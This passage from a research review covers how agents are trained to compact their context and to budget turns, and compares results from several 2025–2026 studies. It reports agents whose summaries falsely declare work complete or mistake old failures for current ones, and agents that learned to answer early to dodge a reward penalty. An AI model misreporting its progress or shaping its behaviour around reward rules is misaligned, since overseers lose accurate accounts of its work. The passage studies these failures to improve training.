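Li and colleagues tested how much the summaries matter by keeping the 30-billion-parameter model as the agent and changing only the model that wrote its summaries. The agent solved 50.5 percent of the SWE-bench tasks with its own summaries, 55.5 percent with summaries from Qwen3.5-27B, and 49.0 percent with summaries from the older Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each attempt had only about one summary, so a single summary could determine whether a repair succeeded.

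Claude Opus 5 graded summaries written by the 106-billion-parameter model on 79 tasks, using a scale from 0 to 5. The average grade was 3.52 after training with CompactionRL, compared with 3.30 after training without compaction. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 0.02 to 0.42, so the improvement could be very small. The grade for preserving the task's requirements rose most, from 3.67 to 4.00, while the grade for helping the agent continue without repeating work rose only from 3.05 to 3.15. The share of grades between 0 and 2 fell from 22.2 to 11.9 percent, so training may mainly have prevented bad summaries.

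Summaries grew longer and more detailed during training when the update included their tokens, and shorter when it left them out. The grader's instructions were to judge completeness and density of information, not length, but longer summaries may still have had an advantage.

### Limits on the number of summaries

With unlimited compactions, an agent could continue until it ran out of turns or time. The projects that train with compaction therefore also limit how often an agent can compact or how many tool calls an episode can contain. The table includes two methods discussed below, from *ECHO* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) and *ContextPilot* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2026).

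| Method | Limit on compactions | Treatment of episodes that run over |
|---|---|---|
| SUPO | 2 for search, 7 for CodeGym, 9 for code repair; also 100 turns in the first two | Masked, but their reward still counts in the group average |
| ReSum | None; 60 tool calls at evaluation | Count as failures |
| CompactionRL | 3; also 250 turns at evaluation | Reward depends only on whether the task is solved |
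| ECHO | 5 | No failed episode gets a negative update |
| ContextPilot | 7 context edits | Penalty for exceeding the context length |

SUPO uses the mask-and-keep rule described earlier, and Lu and colleagues tested training without it. When episodes that ran over their limits received a reward of 0 and stayed in the update, the agent learned to avoid summaries. More and more episodes ended within the first window, and the success rate among those that did use a summary fell to zero. On BrowseComp-Plus, the final agent made 10.7 tool calls per question instead of 19.2 and answered 44 percent of questions correctly instead of 53. They stopped that run after three passes through the data instead of five because it was doing so badly.

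The likely reason is that episodes with several summaries are the most likely to reach a limit, so a zero reward for reaching it mostly affects episodes that use summaries, including good ones. The agent can avoid the zero reward by answering early. But masking doesn't always keep episodes long. Lu and colleagues' GRPO agent also trained with masking, and its number of tool calls still declined.

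### Lost details and extra turns

A summary discards information before anyone knows which parts the agent will need. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives this as a reason to keep the full session log outside the context, where the agent can look up earlier events. In the compaction loop described above, the agent can recover a lost detail only by repeating the work that produced it.

Li and colleagues found three recurring errors in poor summaries. Some gave the wrong cause for a failed test, and others described a temporary debugging change as the final repair. Others listed the work as complete because the tests passed, even though the code still violated a stated requirement, which can lead the agent to submit too early. In one case, the agent trained without compaction summarized an old database failure as the current test result, although a later run had succeeded. After the compaction,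 it continued debugging a problem that no longer existed and failed the task.

Better summaries seem to reduce repeated work. In four-window evaluation on SWE-bench Verified, the CompactionRL agent used fewer compactions and tool calls than either the original model or the version whose summary tokens were masked. Li and colleagues think it needed to re-explore the code less. It still made more calls than the agent trained without compaction, so they don't attribute its higher score simply to longer episodes.

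Training with summarization can make search agents take more turns. Xie and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on BrowseComp-Plus with a 32K-token context window and up to five compactions. With SUPO-style summaries, the agent's episodes grew to an average of 62.5 turns and its accuracy reached 36.1 percent, compared with 28.9 percent for GRPO in a single window. A second model's turn count also grew rapidly, but its accuracy fell to 13.3 percent by training step 50, below GRPO's 22.9 percent.

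Xie and colleagues attribute the growth to a single reward reinforcing everything in a successful episode, including redundant searches. Without compaction, many of these episodes would have ended when the context window filled.

The ECHO method keeps a short note on each turn instead of one running summary. At each compaction, when the context window is full, the agent selects up to eight earlier turns whose notes will be kept, and the software adds the latest three. If the episode earns a higher reward than the group average, the update reinforces only the work after the last compaction, the turns whose notes the agent kept to the end, those notes, and the agent's choices of which notes to keep.

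With ECHO, the 32-billion-parameter model used 45.3 turns and answered 43.4 percent of the 83 questions correctly, about six more questions than with SUPO. In a run that kept the notes but gave credit to every turn, episodes again grew longer and accuracy fell, which supports the explanation based on credit. The evidence comes from search, and Xie and colleagues have not yet trained ECHO on real code repair.

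Coding agents may not always need a written summary. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) compares summaries with dropping old command outputs from the context, and finds that dropping them is just as efficient. Keeping the outputs of the latest 10 turns worked better than keeping those of the latest 20. These agents weren't trained to summarize, so the comparison doesn't show how dropping outputs would perform against CompactionRL.

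### Summaries the agent chooses to make

SUPO, ReSum, CompactionRL and ECHO shorten the context according to a rule, usually when it reaches a certain length. The agent influences what the shortened context contains but not when the shortening happens, so it may be interrupted while tracing a bug. Wu and colleagues chose a rule for ReSum because they thought current agents often couldn't manage their own context reliably.

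In *ContextPilot*, the agent decides when to manage its context, using tools that delete or summarize a message, fold the whole history into a searchable index, write notes, and make a plan. Another tool reports the remaining token budget. The agent can therefore summarize when it finishes a subtask, while it still has plenty of room, but each call to these tools is an action it could have used for the task. *Scaling Long-Horizon Agent via Context Folding* describes a related approach, in which an agent opens a separate branch for a subtask and keeps only a short summary of the outcome. The agent's training adds rewards for dividing up the work and managing the context well.

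ContextPilot's agents learn when to shorten their context partly from reward and partly by imitating a stronger model. For question answering over long texts, Pan and colleagues first trained them on examples from that model. Once the context passed a set length, the software that produced these examples allowed only tools for shortening it. The agents imitated the examples without seeing this rule.

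The reinforcement learning that follows gives each context edit its own credit. The software returns to the edits that most changed the context's length or the model's uncertainty, and continues the episode several times from each. A segment's reward is the average reward of all the endings that follow it. If three of four endings succeed, the segment gets 0.75, even in the episode that failed. This addresses a problem Pan and colleagues observed in an earlier agent, which sometimes managed its context well but gave a wrong answer, or searched repeatedly but got the answer right.

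ContextPilot averaged 38.3 percent with one base model and 50.1 percent with another on four sets of web-search questions, compared with 36.3 and 49.1 percent for SUPO. The lead is small, and SUPO did slightly better on one of the four sets with the second model. ContextPilot also has more tools and a different credit rule, so the comparison can't show how much the agent gained from choosing when to summarize. Pan and colleagues haven't yet tested it on coding.

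### Context anxiety

An agent may also stop early because it expects to run out of context, which Anthropic calls "context anxiety." In Anthropic's account of building software for long coding tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 began wrapping up its work prematurely as it approached what it believed was its context limit. Such a belief can be wrong, because an agent can misjudge how much room it has or overlook that the software will compact the context.

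Compaction alone didn't solve the problem. According to Anthropic, the behaviour can persist because the same agent continues with a shortened history instead of starting fresh. A context reset worked. The software clears the window completely and starts a new agent with a structured handoff describing the current state and the next steps. Resets use extra tokens and time, and the new agent depends on the handoff just as a compacted agent depends on its summary.

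The behaviour had largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic removed the resets and ran the agents in one continuous session with automatic compaction. *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the behaviour was gone when the company tried Opus 4.5 in the old software, and that the resets had become "dead weight".

Anthropic's account doesn't establish a cause in training for Sonnet 4.5's habit of wrapping up early. One possible cause is training episodes that earned no reward when the context ran out. SUPO's run without masking shows that such a rule can teach an agent to finish within its first window. But Anthropic's account doesn't describe how the company handled cut-off episodes for either model, and it includes no experiment that varies the context limit in training. Sonnet 4.5 could also have learned the habit from examples of people or other models wrapping up long work, and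 the two models may differ in many other ways that affect when they stop.

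## Whether agents learn to budget their remaining turns

An agent can misjudge its remaining turns as well as its remaining context. To use a limited number of turns well, it must estimate how much work the task still needs, finish within the stated limit, and adapt its plan to that limit. An agent can do one of these without the others. An agent that always submits after five turns stays within any cap of five or more without estimating the work or adapting its plan. Another may correctly predict that a repair needs 30 more turns and still start it with 20 left.

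### Estimating the remaining work

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can estimate partway through a task how much more it will take. They recorded a model working on the task without a budget constraint. They then replayed the recording up to each turn, added a summary of what the model had used so far, and asked the model how much more it would need. The model answered with a range or declared the task impossible. Because the estimates were made afterwards, the tokens spent on them didn't count toward the usage being estimated.

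A range that contains the true figure scores 1 minus the ratio of its width to the true figure, and a range that misses it scores 0. If 2,000 tokens remain, a range of 1,800 to 2,200 scores 0.8. A range of 1,000 to 3,000 scores 0 because it is too wide, and a range of 2,100 to 2,200 scores 0 because it misses the true figure.

The tests covered five models and four tasks: the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, questions that require searching, code repair from SWE-bench, and a simulated warehouse. The models estimated money, time and storage in the warehouse task and mainly tokens in the others, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well they estimate turns. For code repair, which had 64 runs per model, the last column shows the share of estimated ranges that contained the true figure in successful runs.

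| Model | Tasks solved | Average turns | Ranges containing the true figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% | 12.1 | 30.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% | 20.7 | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% | 37.4 | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% | 21.5 | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.3% | 62.9 | 6.5% |

The model that solved the most tasks was not the one whose ranges were right most often. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between task success and estimation, but they describe estimation as the accuracy of the ranges in one place and as judgements of feasibility in another. With at most 20 combinations of model and task, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.7. Estimation seems to be partly a separate skill from solving tasks, but the sample is too small to tell how separate.

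In every combination of model and task, models underestimated the remaining work more often than they overestimated it, and weaker models were more optimistic. In runs that eventually failed, models still judged the task feasible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. They usually did not recognize that it was infeasible until the last fifth of the budget. An agent that underestimates the remaining work thinks it has spare turns when it has none, so this error should lead it to explore or test for too long rather than rush.

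Recognizing that a run will fail has some use even late in the run. Lin and colleagues calculated that automatically stopping a run as soon as the model declared it impossible would save 28 to 64 percent of the tokens in failed runs and lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model.

Training improved the estimates that Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, made in Sokoban. Supervised examples raised its accuracy at judging whether a task was feasible from 25.5 to about 90 percent. The model had more trouble estimating ranges, though the share that contained the true figure rose from 10.5 to 47 percent after supervised training and reinforcement learning. The midpoint of the range was typically off by 28 percent. Reinforcement learning without the supervised examples made the model call every task impossible or give answers in an invalid format.

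The same training reached 57 percent on search questions and 79 percent in the warehouse, so 47 percent isn't a general ceiling. It mostly failed on code repair, where the trained model judged feasibility correctly only 28.9 percent of the time and produced no range that could be scored. Skills also transferred poorly between tasks, with models keeping between 17 and 36 percent of their reward when they moved to a new one. Because the training rewarded only estimates, the results don't show whether a model that estimates better also plans its work differently.

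### Telling the agent how many turns are left

Software can count turns for the agent, but not all coding benchmarks do so. *Scrouting* (2026), a study of how to assign repair tasks to cheaper or more expensive models, inspected the official software for SWE-bench Pro and found a cap of 50 model calls that no prompt mentions. At the cap, the software submits whatever changes the agent has made.

Other projects show the agent a running count, as Song and colleagues did during training. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) allows 120 commands and adds the number used to every observation. The paper reports that without this count, agents tended to explore too much rather than too little, using all their commands and submitting nothing. This report is part of the setup description and isn't backed by a measured comparison.

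Showing agents a turn count doesn't always keep them from running out of turns. *CodeClash* (2025), in which models repeatedly edit programs that compete against each other, shows the current turn and the 30-turn limit after every action, yet some models still often used up their turns. *ProgramBench* (2026), which asks agents to rebuild programs from scratch, gives a warning when fewer than 20 turns or ten minutes remain. That warning can help an agent leave its code in working order, but it comes too late to help the agent decide whether to start a long setup.

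The best measurements of how budget messages affect agents come from web search. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) told untrained agents after each tool response how many calls they had used and how many remained. With limits of 100 searches and 100 page visits, this raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points for all three models on all three question sets.

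The messages also made small budgets more useful. On BrowseComp, a collection of hard search questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 12.6 percent correctly with limits of 100 and no count. With the count and limits of 10, it answered 12.8 percent correctly and made 8.5 searches per question instead of 14.2. Without the count, raising the limits from 30 to 100 increased the average only from 13.8 to 14.2 searches, because the agent stopped when it thought it had an answer or was stuck. Liu and colleagues also gave the agents a short guide to searching at different budget levels, so the count alone may not account for the improvement.

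Software can also shift an agent from exploring to concentrating as its budget runs out, without the model having learned to do so. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search method that keeps several lines of inquiry open and has the model rate each one. The software raises each rating to the power 1/r, where r is the fraction of the budget that remains, and picks a line to continue with probability proportional to the result. With ratings of 0.8 and 0.4 and the full budget left, it picks the better line two thirds of the time. With a quarter of the budget left, the exponent is 4 and it picks the better line 94 percent of the time.

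### Training with a different budget each time

Lamb and colleagues, at Apple and the University of Oxford, tested whether a model can learn to do this itself. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters in two environments. In AppWorld, each turn is a block of Python code that can call the simulated apps several times. In the BabyAI grid world, a turn can contain several moves. The agent sees nothing new until all the moves have run, and one unrecognised move cancels all the moves in that turn.

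Separate agents learned to manage turns, calls to the apps, and tokens, and each agent was shown its remaining budget. In AppWorld, the training budgets ranged from 10 to 29 turns for the larger model and from 10 to 26 for the smaller one. Lamb and colleagues set these limits at the 1st and 90th percentiles of the turns taken by an agent trained for success alone, so the budgets ranged from very tight to fairly generous. The BabyAI budgets ranged from 5 to 34 turns. All eight attempts in a group had the same budget, much as DeepSeek compares attempts only at the same effort level.

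Even when the prompt stated a budget of 36 turns in AppWorld, the larger untrained model solved only 37 percent of tasks within it, and the smaller one 19 percent. Ordinary GRPO with a reward only for success improved on this. The resulting agent used more turns on harder tasks, but about the same number whatever budget the prompt stated. Its reward never depended on the budget, so training did not encourage it to adjust to the stated limit.

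Agents whose reward depended on the budget generally used more turns and tokens when the stated budget was larger, most clearly on hard tasks. When the budget limited app calls, the number of calls they made depended much more on the difficulty of the task than on the stated limit, perhaps because agents have less room to make fewer calls than to pack the same calls into fewer turns.

Lamb and colleagues measured this packing for the larger model in episodes that finished within budget. The agent trained for success alone made about one call per turn at every budget. Agents trained with three of the budget-dependent rewards made about 1.9 calls per turn with a budget of 10 turns, between 1.6 and 1.8 with 15, and 1.5 to 1.6 with 32. In one training episode, an agent with two turns left noted that it could combine several deletions and put them into a single block.

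The prompt told all the agents to batch calls that didn't depend on one another, so they didn't have to discover this themselves, though another instruction asked for small chunks of code. Before training, the model made 1.45 calls per turn with a budget of 15, and training for success alone reduced that number. The budget-dependent rewards taught agents to batch more, especially when turns were scarce. Part of the difference between budgets could also come from the selection of episodes, because the tasks an agent can finish in 10 turns are a different mix from those it can finish in 32.

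### Letting an episode run over its budget

The study compared ten rewards. Most let an agent continue past its stated budget, up to a separate cap of 40 or 50 turns. The table applies each reward to a budget of 20 turns. Its last column covers eight experiments, one for each combination of model size and budget type. The shortfall at each budget is the gap between the share of tasks an agent solved within budget and the highest share achieved with any of the ten rewards.

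| Rule | Success in 10 turns | Success in 30 turns | Failure in 30 turns | Average shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable penalty for any overrun, plus one that grows with its size | 1 | 0.25 to 0.75 | −0.75 to −0.25 | 2.92 |
| Zero reward for any overrun | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Linear penalty from the first turn | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 3.75 |
| S-shaped penalty, only past the budget | 1 | 0.54 | −0.46 | 3.82 |
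| S-shaped penalty from the first turn | 0.73 | 0.27 | −0.73 | 4.31 |
| Reward for success shrinks exponentially past the budget | 1 | 0.37 | 0 | 4.32 |
| Reward of −1 for any overrun | 1 | −1 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Adjustable penalty for any overrun | 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 7.46 |
| Episode stopped at the budget | 1 | 0 (stopped at 20) | 0 (stopped at 20) | 7.56 |
| Linear penalty, only past the budget | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 14.01 |

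The adjustable penalties rise when more than 5 percent of episodes at a given budget exceed it and fall when fewer do. The rule in the bottom row is probably too lenient, since an agent that takes 30 turns instead of 20 still earns three quarters of the reward.

The most relevant comparison for a turn cap is between giving late successes zero reward and stopping attempts at the cap. Both rules give 1 for a success within 20 turns and 0 for everything else. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed in time and the other six would continue to turn 35. Those six have an advantage of −0.25 under either rule. If the software stops them at turn 20, the update discourages only what they did up to then, whereas letting them run applies the same negative advantage to turns 21 to 35 as well, so the update discourages 90 more turns of slow work.

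Lamb and colleagues suggest that this extra training signal explains the difference. The zero-reward rule gives no credit for late successes, so such credit can't be the cause. The rule also doesn't help when no attempt succeeds within the budget, because every advantage is then zero under both rules.

Letting episodes continue past the budget takes more computation. With a budget of 10 turns and an overall cap of 40, an attempt can last four times as long as one stopped at the budget. The comparison gave each method the same number of updates rather than equal computation, so stopping might look better if the saved computation went into more training.

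Zero reward worked in AppWorld, but in Geng and colleagues' run it led to collapse, as the agent came to do less in each turn. Several differences could have prevented this in AppWorld. The prompt stated the budget and recommended doing more in each turn, and the software limited pieces of episodes with a negative advantage to a quarter of each batch. The study didn't test these differences separately.

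A reward of −1 for overrunning generally produced the best compliance but fewer successes than zero reward. One reason is that the penalty discourages agents from continuing near the end of a budget. An agent that gives up in time earns 0. If it continues, it has a probability *p* of finishing in time and earning 1, and otherwise it runs over and earns −1, for an average of 2*p* − 1. Continuing is therefore worthwhile only when *p* is above 0.5, whereas under the zero-reward rule any chance of success is enough. The −1 rule also gives a failure within the budget a higher reward than a correct solution that arrives one turn late. In groups where no attempt succeeds in time, it reinforces the failures that stopped early, much as a cut-off penalty does.

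The linear penalty from the first turn gave agents a reason to save turns even with most of the budget left, but it brought no clear benefit. Its shortfall was slightly larger than that of zero reward. Saving turns also had a drawback, since agents that used more turns generally solved more tasks when Lamb and colleagues counted all successes, including late ones.

The ranking of the rules is somewhat uncertain because most results come from a single training run per method and setting. When Lamb and colleagues repeated two methods with other random seeds, the runs with the lenient linear penalty differed by about 10 points at intermediate budgets. The gap between 3.33 and 7.56 is an average over eight experiments, so it is more reliable than any one run, but it could still change if the experiments were repeated.

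The broader finding that agents can learn to follow a stated budget has better support. It held in AppWorld for budgets between and beyond those used in training, and on 417 harder tasks, some with apps the agents had never used. It also held without retraining on ASTRA, a separate collection of personal-assistant tasks, with budgets of 2 to 14 turns. ASTRA used the same Python interface and advice about batching, which made the transfer easier. No agent stayed within its budget every time, so a strict limit still needs outside enforcement.

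### What a fixed cap leaves out

Zhu and colleagues studied the same problem by giving agents fewer turns than the cap they were trained under. They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The tasks included database queries, function calls, the grid puzzle FrozenLake, and DeepCoder-MT, a set of programming problems in which the agent submits a complete program each turn and receives the test results.

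For each task, the paper compares the untrained model with one trained at the full cap and one trained with BudgetMix, its method of varying the cap. BudgetMix picks a random cap for each group of attempts, from 10 to 100 percent of the full cap in steps of 10, and gives zero reward to attempts that run out of turns. Nothing else in the training changes. The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO. A task counts as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeds.

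| Task (full cap) | Turns at evaluation | Untrained | Trained at full cap | Trained with BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder-MT (10) | One quarter | 34.0% | 29.2% | 38.1% |
| | Full | 48.3% | 59.0% | 61.2% |
| FrozenLake (70) | One quarter | 30.3% | 28.7% | 37.6% |
| | Full | 61.6% | 72.4% | 73.5% |
| Function calls (24) | One quarter | 3.0% | 2.5% | 8.5% |
| | Full | 26.4% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
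| Database queries (10) | One quarter | 23.1% | 23.1% | 28.9% |
| | Full | 33.5% | 46.0% | 47.5% |

At the full cap, ordinary training clearly helped. At a quarter of the cap, the benefit was gone, and on DeepCoder-MT the trained agent did worse than the untrained model. The drop there was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model, from 42.8 to 31.5 percent, while BudgetMix reached 45.5 percent. Some FrozenLake and function-calling tasks are impossible in so few turns, but a good enough first program solves any DeepCoder-MT problem in one turn, so impossible tasks don't explain the drop there.

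The turn counter in the prompt didn't prepare agents trained at the full cap to work with fewer turns, probably because they had seen low counts only late in a problem. With a fixed cap of 10, an agent sees "three turns left" only after seven turns of work, so it never practises starting with three. BudgetMix adds that practice. Averaged over both model sizes and three training algorithms, it raised scores by 7.5 points at a quarter of the cap, 5.3 at half and 4.0 at three quarters. At the full cap, it was about 1 point ahead, so practising with fewer turns didn't harm performance there.

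This differs from a growing cap, under which an agent trains with few turns only at the beginning and could later lose what it learned about short episodes. No study has compared the two approaches on the same tasks. BudgetMix also cuts attempts off at the chosen cap, the rule that did poorly in Lamb and colleagues' comparison. Letting attempts run past the cap but giving them zero reward might improve it.

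The rate of success in at least one of eight attempts can rise because the attempts become more varied, even if a single attempt is no more likely to succeed. A user who runs an agent once might therefore see a different effect.

### Worse single steps, better recovery

To find out why the benefit of training disappeared, Zhu and colleagues took situations from the middle of episodes and had the untrained and trained 4-billion-parameter models each propose 16 next actions. They scored FrozenLake moves by calculating their exact value, and DeepCoder-MT programs by the share of tests they passed.

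The model trained with GRPO at the full cap proposed better actions than the untrained model in only 46.8 percent of DeepCoder-MT situations and 42.8 percent of FrozenLake situations. It was weaker than the untrained model near the start of an episode and stronger near the end. During training on DeepCoder-MT, reward for whole episodes rose by 0.33, while the average quality of single actions fell by 0.10.

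Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison after inserting errors, such as a move away from the goal or a change that broke a program. The trained model did much better after these errors.

| After an inserted error | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
| Situations where the trained model acted better | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Untrained model went on to succeed | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Trained model went on to succeed | 51.3% | 38.5% |

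The trained model corrected a failed function call on its next action 41.4 percent of the time, compared with 27.2 percent for the untrained model. Correcting a failed call uses up turns, so it helps less under a tight cap.

Some of the apparent decline in single actions may be a reasonable way to use plentiful turns rather than a loss of skill, although it becomes a bad habit when the agent has only two or three. With ten turns and an undiscounted reward, an agent can, without losing reward, submit a rough program early to see which tests fail. The quality measure counts the tests passed but not what the agent learns from the failures. In FrozenLake, the measure also discounts later success by 5 percent per turn, which plain GRPO training doesn't do, so slow but safe moves score lower even though the reward never discouraged them.

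With BudgetMix, the quality of single actions held steady or improved slightly during training. In FrozenLake, it ended about 0.1 higher than with full-cap training. Under a random cap, an agent sometimes has no turns left for a second try, so the reward depends on getting the early actions right.

Two other algorithms that assign credit to individual turns still outperformed the untrained model in FrozenLake at a quarter of the cap, scoring about 38 percent even without varied caps. They no longer outperformed it on DeepCoder-MT, where it is harder to tell which turn deserves the credit.

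### Exploration and setup

These experiments show directly that agents can learn to finish sooner, to put more into each turn when turns are scarce, and to succeed under caps of different lengths. They don't show whether agents learn to do the right amount of preparation. DeepCoder-MT requires no preparation, because agents submit a complete program every turn. AppWorld requires exploration, because agents have to look up how each app works. But every agent was prompted to explore first, then summarise, then act, and Lamb and colleagues report only total usage, not usage in each phase.

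A drop in turns is also poor evidence of less preparation, because an agent can read ten files in a single turn with one command. In the earlier repair example, setup took six turns and was the better plan only at caps of 11 or more. If the agent could batch the same setup into two turns, setup would be the better plan at caps of 5 or more. At a cap of 5, the chance of success would be 0.50 with setup and 0.36 without it. Agents that learn to batch could therefore do more setup under a tight cap than they did before.

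The closest evidence from real repositories comes from giving an agent instructions rather than training it. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (Shepard and Albrecht, 2026) gave a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model written guidance about each project, such as where subsystems are and how to run the tests. With 200 steps on SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 25.5 percent of tasks without guidance, 28.3 percent with a basic version that included general advice like reproducing a failure before editing, and 33.0 percent with a version refined by testing it on invented bugs.

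The refined guidance raised the share of tasks on which the agent produced a usable patch by 14.5 percentage points compared with no guidance. About 59 percent of usable patches were correct in every condition, so the benefit came from reaching the right place in the code more often. When Shepard and Albrecht varied the step budget, they found that extra steps soon stopped helping the agent without guidance, and that different kinds of guidance began to help at different budgets. The software kept only about 16,000 tokens of context, which may have made long exploration less productive than it would be in other setups.

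*Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (Zhuo and Liu, 2026) includes a "budget pressure" condition in a study of 408 runs on six real code repositories. The agent can read files and take notes but can't change anything, so it can't install packages, build the project or write tests.

The trained agents were also small, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and their episodes were short, with caps of 10 to 70 turns. The longest cap was in a grid puzzle. Agents for code repair commonly train with 50 to 200 turns, and a single build can decide whether later attempts are worth making. Deciding whether to spend 20 turns on such a build depends on a fair estimate of how much work will follow. In *BAGEN*, much larger models usually underestimated the remaining work, and training on code repair barely improved a smaller model. An agent might still learn a useful rule without making explicit estimates,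 as the AppWorld agents apparently did with batching. To find out, researchers would need to train coding agents under varied caps, then count the tasks they solve and the turns they spend on setup, tests and reading at each cap.
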